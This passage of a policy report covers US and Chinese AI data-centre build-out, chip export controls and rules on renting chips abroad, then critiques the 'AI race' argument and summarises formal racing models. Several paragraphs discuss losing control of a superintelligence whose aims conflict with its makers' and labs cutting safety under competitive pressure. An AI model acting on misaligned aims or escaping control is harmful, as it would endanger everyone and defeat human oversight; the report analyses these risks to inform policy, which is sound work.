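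The most concrete change so far is at PJM, the country's largest grid operator, which FERC ordered in December 2025 to offer three new services to data centres built beside a power plant. FERC largely upheld the order in June. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) describes the services as options for customers who are willing and able to limit what they draw from the grid. One gives a customer a firm right to a fixed amount of power. Another supplies power only when the grid has room, and the third does the same on an interim basis.

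An interim connection could be very valuable. The 100-megawatt site in the Carnegie model earns about $274,000 an hour. If it connected a year early and in return shut down for 100 hours a year for two years, until the grid was ready for it, it would gain $543 million from opening sooner. The shutdowns would lose it about $55 million in revenue, or less if it had its own generators for those hours.

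This can go only as far as FERC's powers over the states allow. In October the commission rejected most of PJM's plan for curtailing large users without matching new generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that the commission thought the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory. A year after the Energy Secretary's direction, the federal government had changed the terms on which some sites can connect, but had not settled who loses power when supply falls short.

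Washington has done little to secure demand. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even if paid all at once, the full $800 million would be about half a per cent of global spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

### Keeping chips from China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Sellers need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. Since November 2023, the restrictions have depended on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going, so sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore also need a licence. BIS confirmed this on 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*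 (2026). "D:5" is the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Some restrictions have also loosened. In January 2026, BIS began case-by-case reviews of sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip that predates the Blackwell generation (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, shipments of each product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers in the United States receive.

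Beijing has also limited these sales. Chinese authorities asked large technology companies to consider domestic chips first after the H200 offer, Asia Times reports. This secures demand for Chinese chip makers such as Huawei but leaves China's AI companies with less computing power in the short run.

China's domestic chip production cannot yet fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's output of AI compute is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

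China's share of the world's data-centre power is much larger than its share of advanced AI clusters. If it had as much AI computing per megawatt as the United States, it would have about three times its present amount. That is probably an upper limit on what it would have without export controls, because money is also scarcer in China. In April 2026, Kyle Chan told a House committee that both export controls and limited capital hold back Chinese labs.

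Smuggling weakens export controls on chips. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade records can differ for other reasons.

### Renting what they cannot buy

Chinese companies could also legally get around the controls by renting chips they could not import in other countries and using them over the internet. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives several examples. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

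The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that remote access to AI chips would supply about 24 per cent of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026 and 31 per cent by the end of 2027. About three-quarters of this rented capacity is in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which cites Deutsche Welle.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total compute, including rented chips, at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Together, the two estimates imply that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about 670,000 H100s abroad, about 500,000 of them in Southeast Asia. Given ChinaTalk's range, the total rented abroad could be from about 430,000 to 1.2 million.

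Tan finds that the main argument for closing the gap is that it seems inconsistent to ban the sale of a chip but allow a Chinese company to rent it. He also gives reasons for leaving the gap open. American intelligence agencies may learn something about Chinese AI from companies that use American clouds. Washington can cut off access suddenly only once, so it might want to save the measure for a more dangerous moment. A ban on renting could also push China to develop its own chips faster or to retaliate. In 2025 it retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and weapons. China controls 93 per cent of the world's magnet production.

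### The November 2026 licensing rule

BIS tried to close the gap with a rule published on 19 November 2026, according to its *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. The rule came days after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that American officials suspect of helping to divert chips to China.

Under the rule, anyone sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and 12 million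 is enough for

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750 chips. At the power xAI's Colossus uses per chip, these would need less than one megawatt. Almost any data centre that trains large models for a Chinese company would therefore exceed the limit, and an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites.

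The rule also covers chips that have already arrived. If a data centre starts renting its machines to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs permission. Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide case by case, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content. This could cover the software that chooses TikTok videos, for example, but not a chatbot.

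The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. But Amazon would still need permission to rent a large block of those chips to ByteDance.

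A court could strike down part of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to treat providing computing capacity as a service outside its regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this power, but Congress has not passed it. The rule regulates how people use exported chips, which may be a firmer legal basis than regulating the service directly.

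The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* notes that Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States. Tan suggests they have probably preferred other countries because American agencies can more easily monitor activity on US soil. If some now accept the risk of being monitored, the rule would shift construction from Malaysia to the United States and reduce China's computing by less than the equivalent of 670,000 chips.

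Lenders began pulling back before BIS had refused any licence under the rule's 90-day process. NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*, a syndicated report, says some lenders delayed a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian sites serve ByteDance. Banks or funds were also reconsidering or turning down loans of $480 million, $372 million and $300 million to companies with Chinese customers. These loans total about $7.8 billion, nearly a sixth of the $49 billion lent to data-centre companies in the Asia-Pacific region since 2023.

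S&P analysts expect lenders to stay cautious even if Washington withdraws the rule. Ben Kostrzewa, a trade lawyer, thinks the rule will slow the market without stopping it. A licence condition can have the same effect as a shortage of capital, because a bank will not make a long-term loan that depends on a tenant who may be gone by February.

### The threat to tax building abroad

On 20 November, the day after the rule took effect, President Trump said he would put a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. He gave no rate, legal basis or timetable. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* that Trump had not yet told his officials, and that none of the White House releases that day set out a policy.

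His one example was an unnamed company that wants to build in Finland. Google had announced in September that it would invest €13 billion there. The Standard (2026) adds that Equinix and Digital Realty, two large American operators, have many sites abroad, partly because some services, such as payments, need computers close to their users.

The threatened tax conflicts with the chip rule, which had just made it easier for American companies than for others to equip sites in Southeast Asia. Trump cited rivalry with China to justify the tax, but it would fall on American companies and their customers in allied countries.

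Even a modest tax could affect where companies build. In the Carnegie model, the top-ranked UAE beats the United States by only about 4 per cent of a site's value, or $400 million for 100 megawatts, so a tax costing more than that would cancel the advantage. But American grids are already short of connections, and moving projects home could lengthen the queue. A company might also drop a foreign site without building an American one, particularly if the site was meant to serve nearby customers. So far, the threat of a tax has at most made some companies wait.

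### China's own building

Since 2022, China's "East Data, West Computing" policy has encouraged companies to build data centres in the west and north, where electricity is plentiful but the largest cities are far away, and to send work there from the crowded east. Ulanqab, a windy, cold city in Inner Mongolia, now has one of the resulting clusters. It is close enough to Beijing to run many everyday services, while sites farther west suit tasks where delays matter less, such as training.

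At an official conference in 2025, China reported 788 exaflops (788 billion billion operations a second) of AI computing capacity as of June that year. That equals about 800,000 H100s, each of which performs about 989 trillion operations a second at the same 16-bit precision. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that capacity will reach 2,782 exaflops by 2028. ChinaTalk's estimate is three and a half times the official figure, but it is more recent and includes machines rented abroad.

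The Chinese government's reported $295 billion plan works out to $59 billion a year. Amazon spent more than that in the third quarter of 2026, and the four American hyperscalers plan to spend about twelve times that annual figure this year. Construction is cheaper in China, so the same money would build more, but the government cannot buy many of the best chips at any price.

Many Chinese data centres built with local government support reportedly run at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity. A separate demand-based estimate by ChinaTalk assumes that about 20 per cent of the country's installed chips are in use at any moment, though ChinaTalk describes such figures as contested. Local officials may have built centres to meet a target, without a customer in mind, or bought chips that do not suit today's models. Raising the share of chips in use from 20 to 40 per cent would add as much useful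 computing as doubling the stock of chips. Using existing chips more fully may be cheaper than building new centres, though old and scattered chips cannot easily train a large model together.

### The Gulf, Europe and Malaysia

Gulf governments can supply nearly everything except the chips. In the UAE, the state controls much of the land, energy and investment capital, which helps to explain why sites there open so quickly. But the chips require American export licences, so Washington can decide how fast the Gulf builds. The Commerce Department eased its export controls on the UAE in July 2026, according to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Rivalry with China has helped the Gulf get access to chips, because American officials would rather the region use American technology than Chinese.

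A government gains little from offering public money if its procedure for awarding the money is slow, as the European Union's plan for AI "gigafactories" shows. The EU plans up to five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each, supported by a €20 billion fund. All five would hold about 500,000 chips, as many as Amazon says it installs in 12 weeks, though the chips may differ greatly in power. The European Commission had meant to invite formal bids by the end of 2025, but the invitation was delayed.

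Malaysia has to balance the United States against China. A paper for Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute, calls it a "compute neutral" whose choices will help determine whether American controls hold. The digital ministry says 16 of the country's 27 new data centres are in the southern state of Johor. Malaysia judges new projects partly by how much power and water they would use, and its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

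These conditions can help both Malaysia's residents and Washington. A record of electricity use shows whether a site strains the grid and whether it is running many more chips than its operator admits. But analysts told The Straits Times that the American rule could hurt Malaysia more than any other country, because Malaysia has gained the most from building for Chinese customers.

### Data centres as military targets

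When governments treat computing as a source of military power, their enemies have a reason to attack it. Tan notes that Chinese companies have been renting the same kinds of chips that the Pentagon uses for automated targeting projects. An attacker usually cannot tell whether a data hall is running weapons software or a bank's website, and may not care.

This risk became real in the Gulf in 2026, during the war in Iran. In March Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centres in the UAE, and that a strike nearby had damaged another in Bahrain. These sites served ordinary businesses, whose services also went down.

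An attack can cost much more than the repairs, because a site that loses a large transformer may earn nothing until a replacement arrives. The danger is greater at the largest campuses because many gigawatts' worth of equipment depends on a few substations and cooling plants.

Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so owners need separate cover or must bear the risk themselves. A modest premium could cancel the Gulf's financial advantage. If a 100-megawatt building costs $1.2 billion and accounts for a fifth of the site's total cost, the whole site costs about $6 billion. War insurance at 0.8 per cent of that would cost $48 million a year. Over twelve years, discounted at 6 per cent, this comes to about $400 million, which is the UAE's entire financial advantage over the United States in the Carnegie model. A host government could pay the premium, but its taxpayers would then bear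 the risk.

### Which instruments matter most

The table ranks the instruments by how large an effect they could plausibly have. The order is a rough judgement, because some instruments affect the amount of computing and others affect when it arrives.

| Instrument | What it could plausibly change | Effect by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US controls on chip sales to China | China might have up to three times as much AI computing without them | Large, though smuggling and renting have weakened it |
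| US rule on rented chips | About 24 per cent of China's computing, less whatever moves to American sites | About $7.8 billion of loans delayed or in doubt |
| Faster American grid connections | Up to a year for each site that waits for the grid | New services at PJM |
| China's reported $295 billion plan | $59 billion of spending a year, if it can find the chips | None yet |
| American state tax incentives | $338 million per 100-megawatt site, worth about seven months of delay | Already in use; probably affect location more than total building |
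| US federal land and permitting order | Months for the few sites it covers | Little or no running capacity |
| US defence contracts with the labs | Well under 1 per cent of cloud spending | Small |
| US tax on building abroad | Unknown without a rate | At most some hesitation |

Rivalry has so far done more to slow construction in China and Southeast Asia than to speed it up in the United States. American companies would probably have built at nearly the same pace in 2026 without the Action Plan, since customers were waiting and the grid reforms had barely begun. Those reforms could matter much more by 2028, but builders who install their own turbines will gain less from them.

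## The argument that a country must win the AI race

American officials and executives often defend the pace of the build-out by saying that the United States must beat China in AI. The full argument has five premises:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain lasting power over others.
2. The amount of compute each country builds in the next few years will decide who leads.
3. The rival is after the same prize.
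4. The rival would not slow down if this country did.
5. Losing would be worse than the extra danger that comes from hurrying.

The conclusion that the country should build as fast as it can depends on all five premises. For example, if talented researchers mattered more than compute, a government should hurry to recruit them instead. If China would match American restraint, both countries could slow down without either falling behind.

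The argument can speed up building even if it is unsound, because officials may act on it anyway. Companies may also ignore it even if it is sound.

### Whether a lead would last

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as proclaiming in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It also quotes the political scientist Graham Allison, who expects AI to be at the forefront of the "fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen". A Thucydidean rivalry is a struggle between an established power and a rising one.

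The argument that a lead in AI would last depends on AI that improves itself. A company first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. The AGI then does much of the research on its successor, which does the next round even faster. A lead of a few months could grow into an enormous gap. The leading state might then use superintelligence to find its enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or to build an impenetrable missile defence, and the enemy's nuclear weapons would no longer deter it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead. One of his fears was that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent.

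James Fearon, another political scientist, doubts that even a superintelligence could easily overcome the countermeasures a threatened state would take. Other critics expect spies to steal the leader's advances, which would make any advantage brief. Supporters can reply that a brief advantage is enough if the leader uses it at once. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no evidence exists to settle the matter.

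Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a more modest claim that is easier to defend. A country that hosts compute can tax and regulate it, and its armed forces do not risk losing access to it in a crisis. Countries cannot stockpile AI services as they can oil, so a country or bloc could hurt others by withholding even a small share of the world's compute. But this power lasts only a few years, until the chips are out of date. That makes it a good reason to keep building for decades, but a much weaker reason to accept extra danger to build a few months faster, because the contest has no end.

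### Whether compute decides who leads

Kuehn thinks the contest now depends more on who can build, finance, power and deploy the infrastructure to run AI at scale than on who can make the most capable model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a government can increase its compute faster than its supply of talent or data. They quote the phrase "No chip, no AI" from researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

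One objection is that better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run this will probably allow people to develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. The country with the most chips could use the better algorithms too, so it would still have a head start, but that would not give it control. Another objection is that a country does not automatically control the models trained in an American company's data centre on its soil, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge.

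Even if compute decides who leads, building faster has only a limited effect on the balance between the United States and China. China has enough power and land but is short of chips. It generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, up from a third as much in 2000. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect its output of AI chips in 2026 to be 1 to 2 per cent of America's.

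A rough calculation suggests that a government that cares about the ratio of American to Chinese AI compute should worry more about chip sales to China than about permits that delay construction by a few months. The American lead in advanced AI clusters is about five to one. If American compute doubles every year, opening every American site three months late would cut the lead at any given moment to about 4.2 to one, and opening every site a year late would cut it to 2.5 to one. If China instead had three times as much AI compute, roughly the most it might have without export controls, the lead would be only about 1.7 to one.

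Export controls may become less effective over time. China has put more than $150 billion into its AI supply chain since 2014, and in 2024 it added a support package worth up to $47.5 billion. "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves," Trump said in November, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he is right, the speed of American construction will matter more once China can make enough good chips to fill its own data centres.

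### What China is trying to do

Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe China's spending on chips and AI as an all-out effort to close the gap. But a country can try hard to catch up in an important industry without trying to reach superintelligence first.

The Chinese government's published plans stress the wide use of AI. In July 2026, its main planning agency and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). According to a Chinese government summary, the plan also promotes deeper use of AI across industries and joint training of digital talent. The plan is weak evidence of what Beijing wants, because a document written for foreign partners would be unlikely to announce a bid for dominance.

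Rendall and colleagues see no public sign that China intends to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also don't see the secrecy and technology controls that both sides of the nuclear arms race imposed. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was created and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors". In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, openly recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

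Beijing's treatment of chips also suggests it has other priorities. A government in a desperate hurry would probably have taken as many of Nvidia's H200s as it could, rather than steering companies towards domestic chips. It would also have gathered its chips in a few large training centres instead of leaving many in little-used local ones.

These facts would also fit a country that wanted superintelligence but could not get the chips, since it would have to promote cheap, widely used AI in the meantime. China's actions are therefore weaker evidence of its aims than they would be if it could buy chips freely. Its reported $295 billion data-centre plan could support either the pursuit of superintelligence or the wide use of AI. An order to hand most of the country's best chips to one or two labs, or a decision to stop Chinese companies from publishing their strongest models, would be clearer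 evidence of a race.

China's aims could also change. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. The American government could therefore make the third premise true by acting on it.

Someone who worries about Chinese military power can accept most of this and still want an American lead, because China could use AI to plan attacks or find targets without having superintelligence. But that concern is a stronger reason to stay ahead in particular military uses than to build every commercial data centre as quickly as possible.

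### Whether China would match restraint

The businessman Kevin O'Leary, who plans a nine-gigawatt data centre in Utah, said on CNN that anyone who wanted China to lead should "just stop building data centers". The Common Dreams opinion article *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* quotes him as an example of the rhetoric it criticises. He assumes that China would carry on if America stopped. The two governments' 2026 talks are the obvious place to look for evidence of whether it would.

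In May, after Trump visited China, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, both governments published almost the same account, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Both said they had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China said the next exchange would take place in November, while the White House said it would take place by November.

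The two governments' September accounts differed on one small point. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. China's State Council announced the same agreements but used the term AI. The difference is a reason to be cautious about agreements that only one government reports.

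In mid-November, the incident channel was not yet working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Senior officials mostly contacted each other directly instead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use the coming talks to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. Shortly before the talks, the United States signed a declaration with nine partner countries on protecting AI supply chains. China's Foreign Ministry responded that it opposed exclusive groupings.

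Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. On the American side, Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in AI's military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his claim and the account by Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi speaks only of keeping AI under human control. Neither government has explained how a military agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

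The next day, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to India TV. He did not say what the guardrails would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, attributes the plan to Trump, which is not official confirmation.

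Both governments have therefore confirmed that they will talk about risks and set up a channel for incidents. Neither step requires either country to slow down, so the talks do not show whether China would match American restraint. The United States has not offered any, and Trump said after the September summit that his country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

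An offer of a mutual limit might well fail. Freezing both countries at their present levels would leave China far behind, so Beijing could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted by Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. Each side would also have to let the other check that it was keeping its promise. Large data centres are easier to find than new algorithms, but Rendall and colleagues regard it as an open question whether states would accept enough monitoring.

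The two governments may also want different things from talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that in an earlier AI dialogue, China seemed mainly interested in stabilising relations, while American officials focused on national security and technical risk. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with narrow technical problems. It says the two sides will probably agree on red lines (limits neither may cross) only after a gradual process has built some trust.

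Countries can cooperate on safety without agreeing to slow down. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues argue that the same logic applies to AI, because no state benefits when its rival loses control of a dangerous system. If a lab in one country found a reliable way to make AI follow its makers' intentions, its government would have good reason to share the method.

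The United States could also show some restraint without China's cooperation. Trump said in September that it led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". If so, American labs could hold back a new model for three months of testing and still be at least nine months ahead. Aschenbrenner made a similar point in favour of racing, arguing that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right. The fourth premise therefore matters most when the lead is small or the pause is long, and claims that America is far ahead weaken the case against a short delay.

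### Whether losing is worse than hurrying

Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, concedes that AI surveillance poses huge dangers but says people "will have far fewer rights if America's not in the lead". Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments might also be more likely to cause a catastrophe with AI, because they suppress dissent and discourage officials from reporting bad news. Both practices contributed to disasters such as Chernobyl.

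Rendall and colleagues reply that racing has three dangers. The United States could lose the race. The race could lead to war, perhaps over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. People could also lose control of a superintelligence whose aims conflict with theirs, and the country that built it would then suffer along with everyone else. Haste makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time to solve the technical problems and encourages labs to loosen their safeguards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had made a similar case against racing to AGI in 2025.

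The first premise also increases the danger of war. If the winner would gain permanent dominance, a country that saw itself losing would have a strong reason to attack its rival's data centres first. Rendall and colleagues think governments are unlikely to launch such an attack while superintelligence still sounds like science fiction, but more likely to if it became obvious that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself.

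A simple example shows when racing could reduce the risk of an accident. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent if a democracy leads and 10 per cent if an authoritarian state leads. If nobody hurries, the democracy has a 70 per cent chance of leading, so the total risk is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% = 6.5%.

Now suppose that racing raises the democracy's chance of leading to 90 per cent, but haste adds two percentage points to the risk whoever leads. The total becomes

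0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 12% = 7.5%.

In this example, racing makes a catastrophe more likely, even though it makes the safer country more likely to lead. It would reduce the risk only if haste added less than one percentage point. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. The example also leaves out the harm of living under a rival's domination, which could justify accepting some extra risk. How much depends on how bad that domination would be compared with a catastrophe that might kill everyone.

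People who fear losing the race may not weigh these dangers calmly. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in 2025 that officials might tolerate a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control rather than fall behind. They compared this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

An American victory could also threaten freedom at home because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, a monopoly on superintelligence could help an American leader become a dictator. A citizen who fears permanent tyranny therefore needs to know who inside the country would control the technology and how far courts and legislatures could restrain them.

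Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to stay ahead, but they do not think everyone should build as fast as possible. They say there is no need for "an overall acceleration in the AI buildout", only for a larger share of it to take place in democracies. They think a clear lead would reduce the pressure to neglect safety. Their main advice is to shorten waits for permits and power. While chips are scarce, faster permits in one country will partly attract chips that would otherwise have gone to another. If chips became plentiful, the same reforms would speed up the whole build-out.

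### Whether China is a pretext

Common Dreams makes the harsher criticism that technology executives and officials use the Chinese threat to justify an AI programme most Americans dislike. O'Leary, for example, invoked China when residents of Box Elder County opposed his data centre, and Karp did so when people worried about surveillance. Common Dreams also asks why two summits produced so little on AI if the stakes are really so high.

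Rendall and colleagues think some people sincerely believe in the race while others may be exaggerating it. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and profit from policies that favour building. In August 2026, Zuckerberg praised "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and Meta would benefit from both.

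O'Leary stands to gain from the argument, but that does not show that China is harmless. Better evidence of whether officials believe the argument is whether they act on it when doing so hurts their other interests. The American record is mixed. Washington has banned many chip sales that would have been very profitable for Nvidia, which is hard to explain if the threat is only an excuse to help technology companies. Yet the Trump administration has also allowed some H200 sales, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling American chips to China. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the American government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

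The charge that the race argument is a pretext is most convincing when an executive cites competition with China to oppose a local permit requirement or a safety rule that would cost the company money. The executive gives up nothing by making the argument, and rarely explains how one delayed site or one week of testing would change the balance between the countries.

### What would be built without the rivalry

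If the rivalry between states ended, most American construction would probably continue. Kuehn points out that governments do not build data centres. Customers would still want more computing than cloud companies can supply, and builders would still lose money by opening late. The companies would still be racing each other, and Zuckerberg, for example, worried about another company reaching superintelligence first.

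Some private investment may depend indirectly on the rivalry. An investor might back an American lab because Washington seems unlikely to let a leading one fail, or because the investor fears a Chinese lead. Outsiders cannot easily measure how common these motives are. But the largest builders paid for most of their 2026 spending from their own operations, mainly cloud services, advertising and online shopping, which do not depend on rivalry with China.

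The end of the rivalry could even increase building worldwide, though the United States might build a little more slowly. If China tripled its AI compute once export controls ended, the addition would equal about 28 per cent of the compute in the world's advanced AI clusters in 2025. Chinese companies would at first have to buy many of the same chips as everyone else, so American builders might get fewer of them or pay more. Over several years, chip makers could expand to serve both markets.

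Of the main government decisions, chip controls depend most on the rivalry, since they would have little purpose without it. Trump's threat to tax American companies that build abroad partly depends on it. He said that "China will take all of them", meaning the data centres, but he also wants the investment to stay in the United States.

Resistance to regulation probably comes next. Trump has long argued that rules would hold back American companies and help China. At the Shenzhen summit he warned again that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He announced the joint guardrails a day later. This fits the idea that he objects less to rules that also bind China, though he was also under pressure from growing technology outages at home, according to KJZZ. If the rivalry ended, companies would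 still lobby against costly rules, but they could no longer argue that regulating American companies helps China.

Permits depend least on the rivalry, because local officials have their own reasons to want or refuse a data centre. Even Trump appealed partly to local self-interest when he urged communities in November to accept data centres, saying "Make them pay you."

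## What models and experiments say about racing

American labs would still compete with each other if the rivalry with China ended, so it matters whether that competition is a race. In a race, the reward depends on finishing before rivals, which gives each competitor a reason to go faster than it would alone. Suppose a lab finishes a new model at date t, d months ahead of the next lab. It would prefer an earlier t even without rivals, but it is in a race only if its payoff also rises with d.

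In ordinary competition, d matters little. Two bakers on the same street compete on price and quality, and one who opens a month late can still win customers with better bread. In an arms race, each state compares its stock of weapons with its rival's and adds more when it falls behind. This has no finishing line and can go on for decades. Cloud companies that rent out chips compete mostly like the bakers, while labs trying to be first with a more capable model are closer to runners in a race. Governments that compare national totals of compute are closer to states in an arms race.

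Each lab has a reason to hurry because being ahead brings rewards, but the labs cannot all be ahead. If hurrying is also dangerous, they can all end up worse off.

### A race with a disaster at the end

Economists had modelled patent races since the 1970s. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added the possibility that the winner causes a disaster. A journal published the model in 2016, and later work on AI races builds on it.

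In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity between the teams.

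Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If two teams dislike losing to each other only half as much (e = 0.5), they choose full safety and the risk disappears.

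Surprisingly, more information increases the risk, which rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each of the two teams knows its own capability, or if both know each other's as well. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead.

The teams in this model choose once and cannot respond to each other. The model also does not include calendar time, so it cannot be used to estimate how many months a race saves or what a delay is worth.

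### What a racing lab needs to accept a delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, working paper, November 2026) models a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute between serving customers, safety research and research into more capable models. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the lab chooses a single share for capability research that applies for the whole period.

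Faster research is dangerous because new models may have properties nobody has seen before, and because they arrive before safety researchers have learned much. Delay gives safety research more time, but it also means more months of running models that are already dangerous. In Gan's baseline, the extra safety knowledge matters more, so delay reduces the total danger.

Gan measures this danger as cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718, so a probability of 75 per cent corresponds to H = 1.39. V is the amount by which H falls if every lab takes one more month. If V is 1 per cent, a month's delay lowers H by 0.01.

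The other symbols are:

- N, the number of labs.
- r, the discount rate per month.
- κ (kappa), the value of a lead. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by e^κ.
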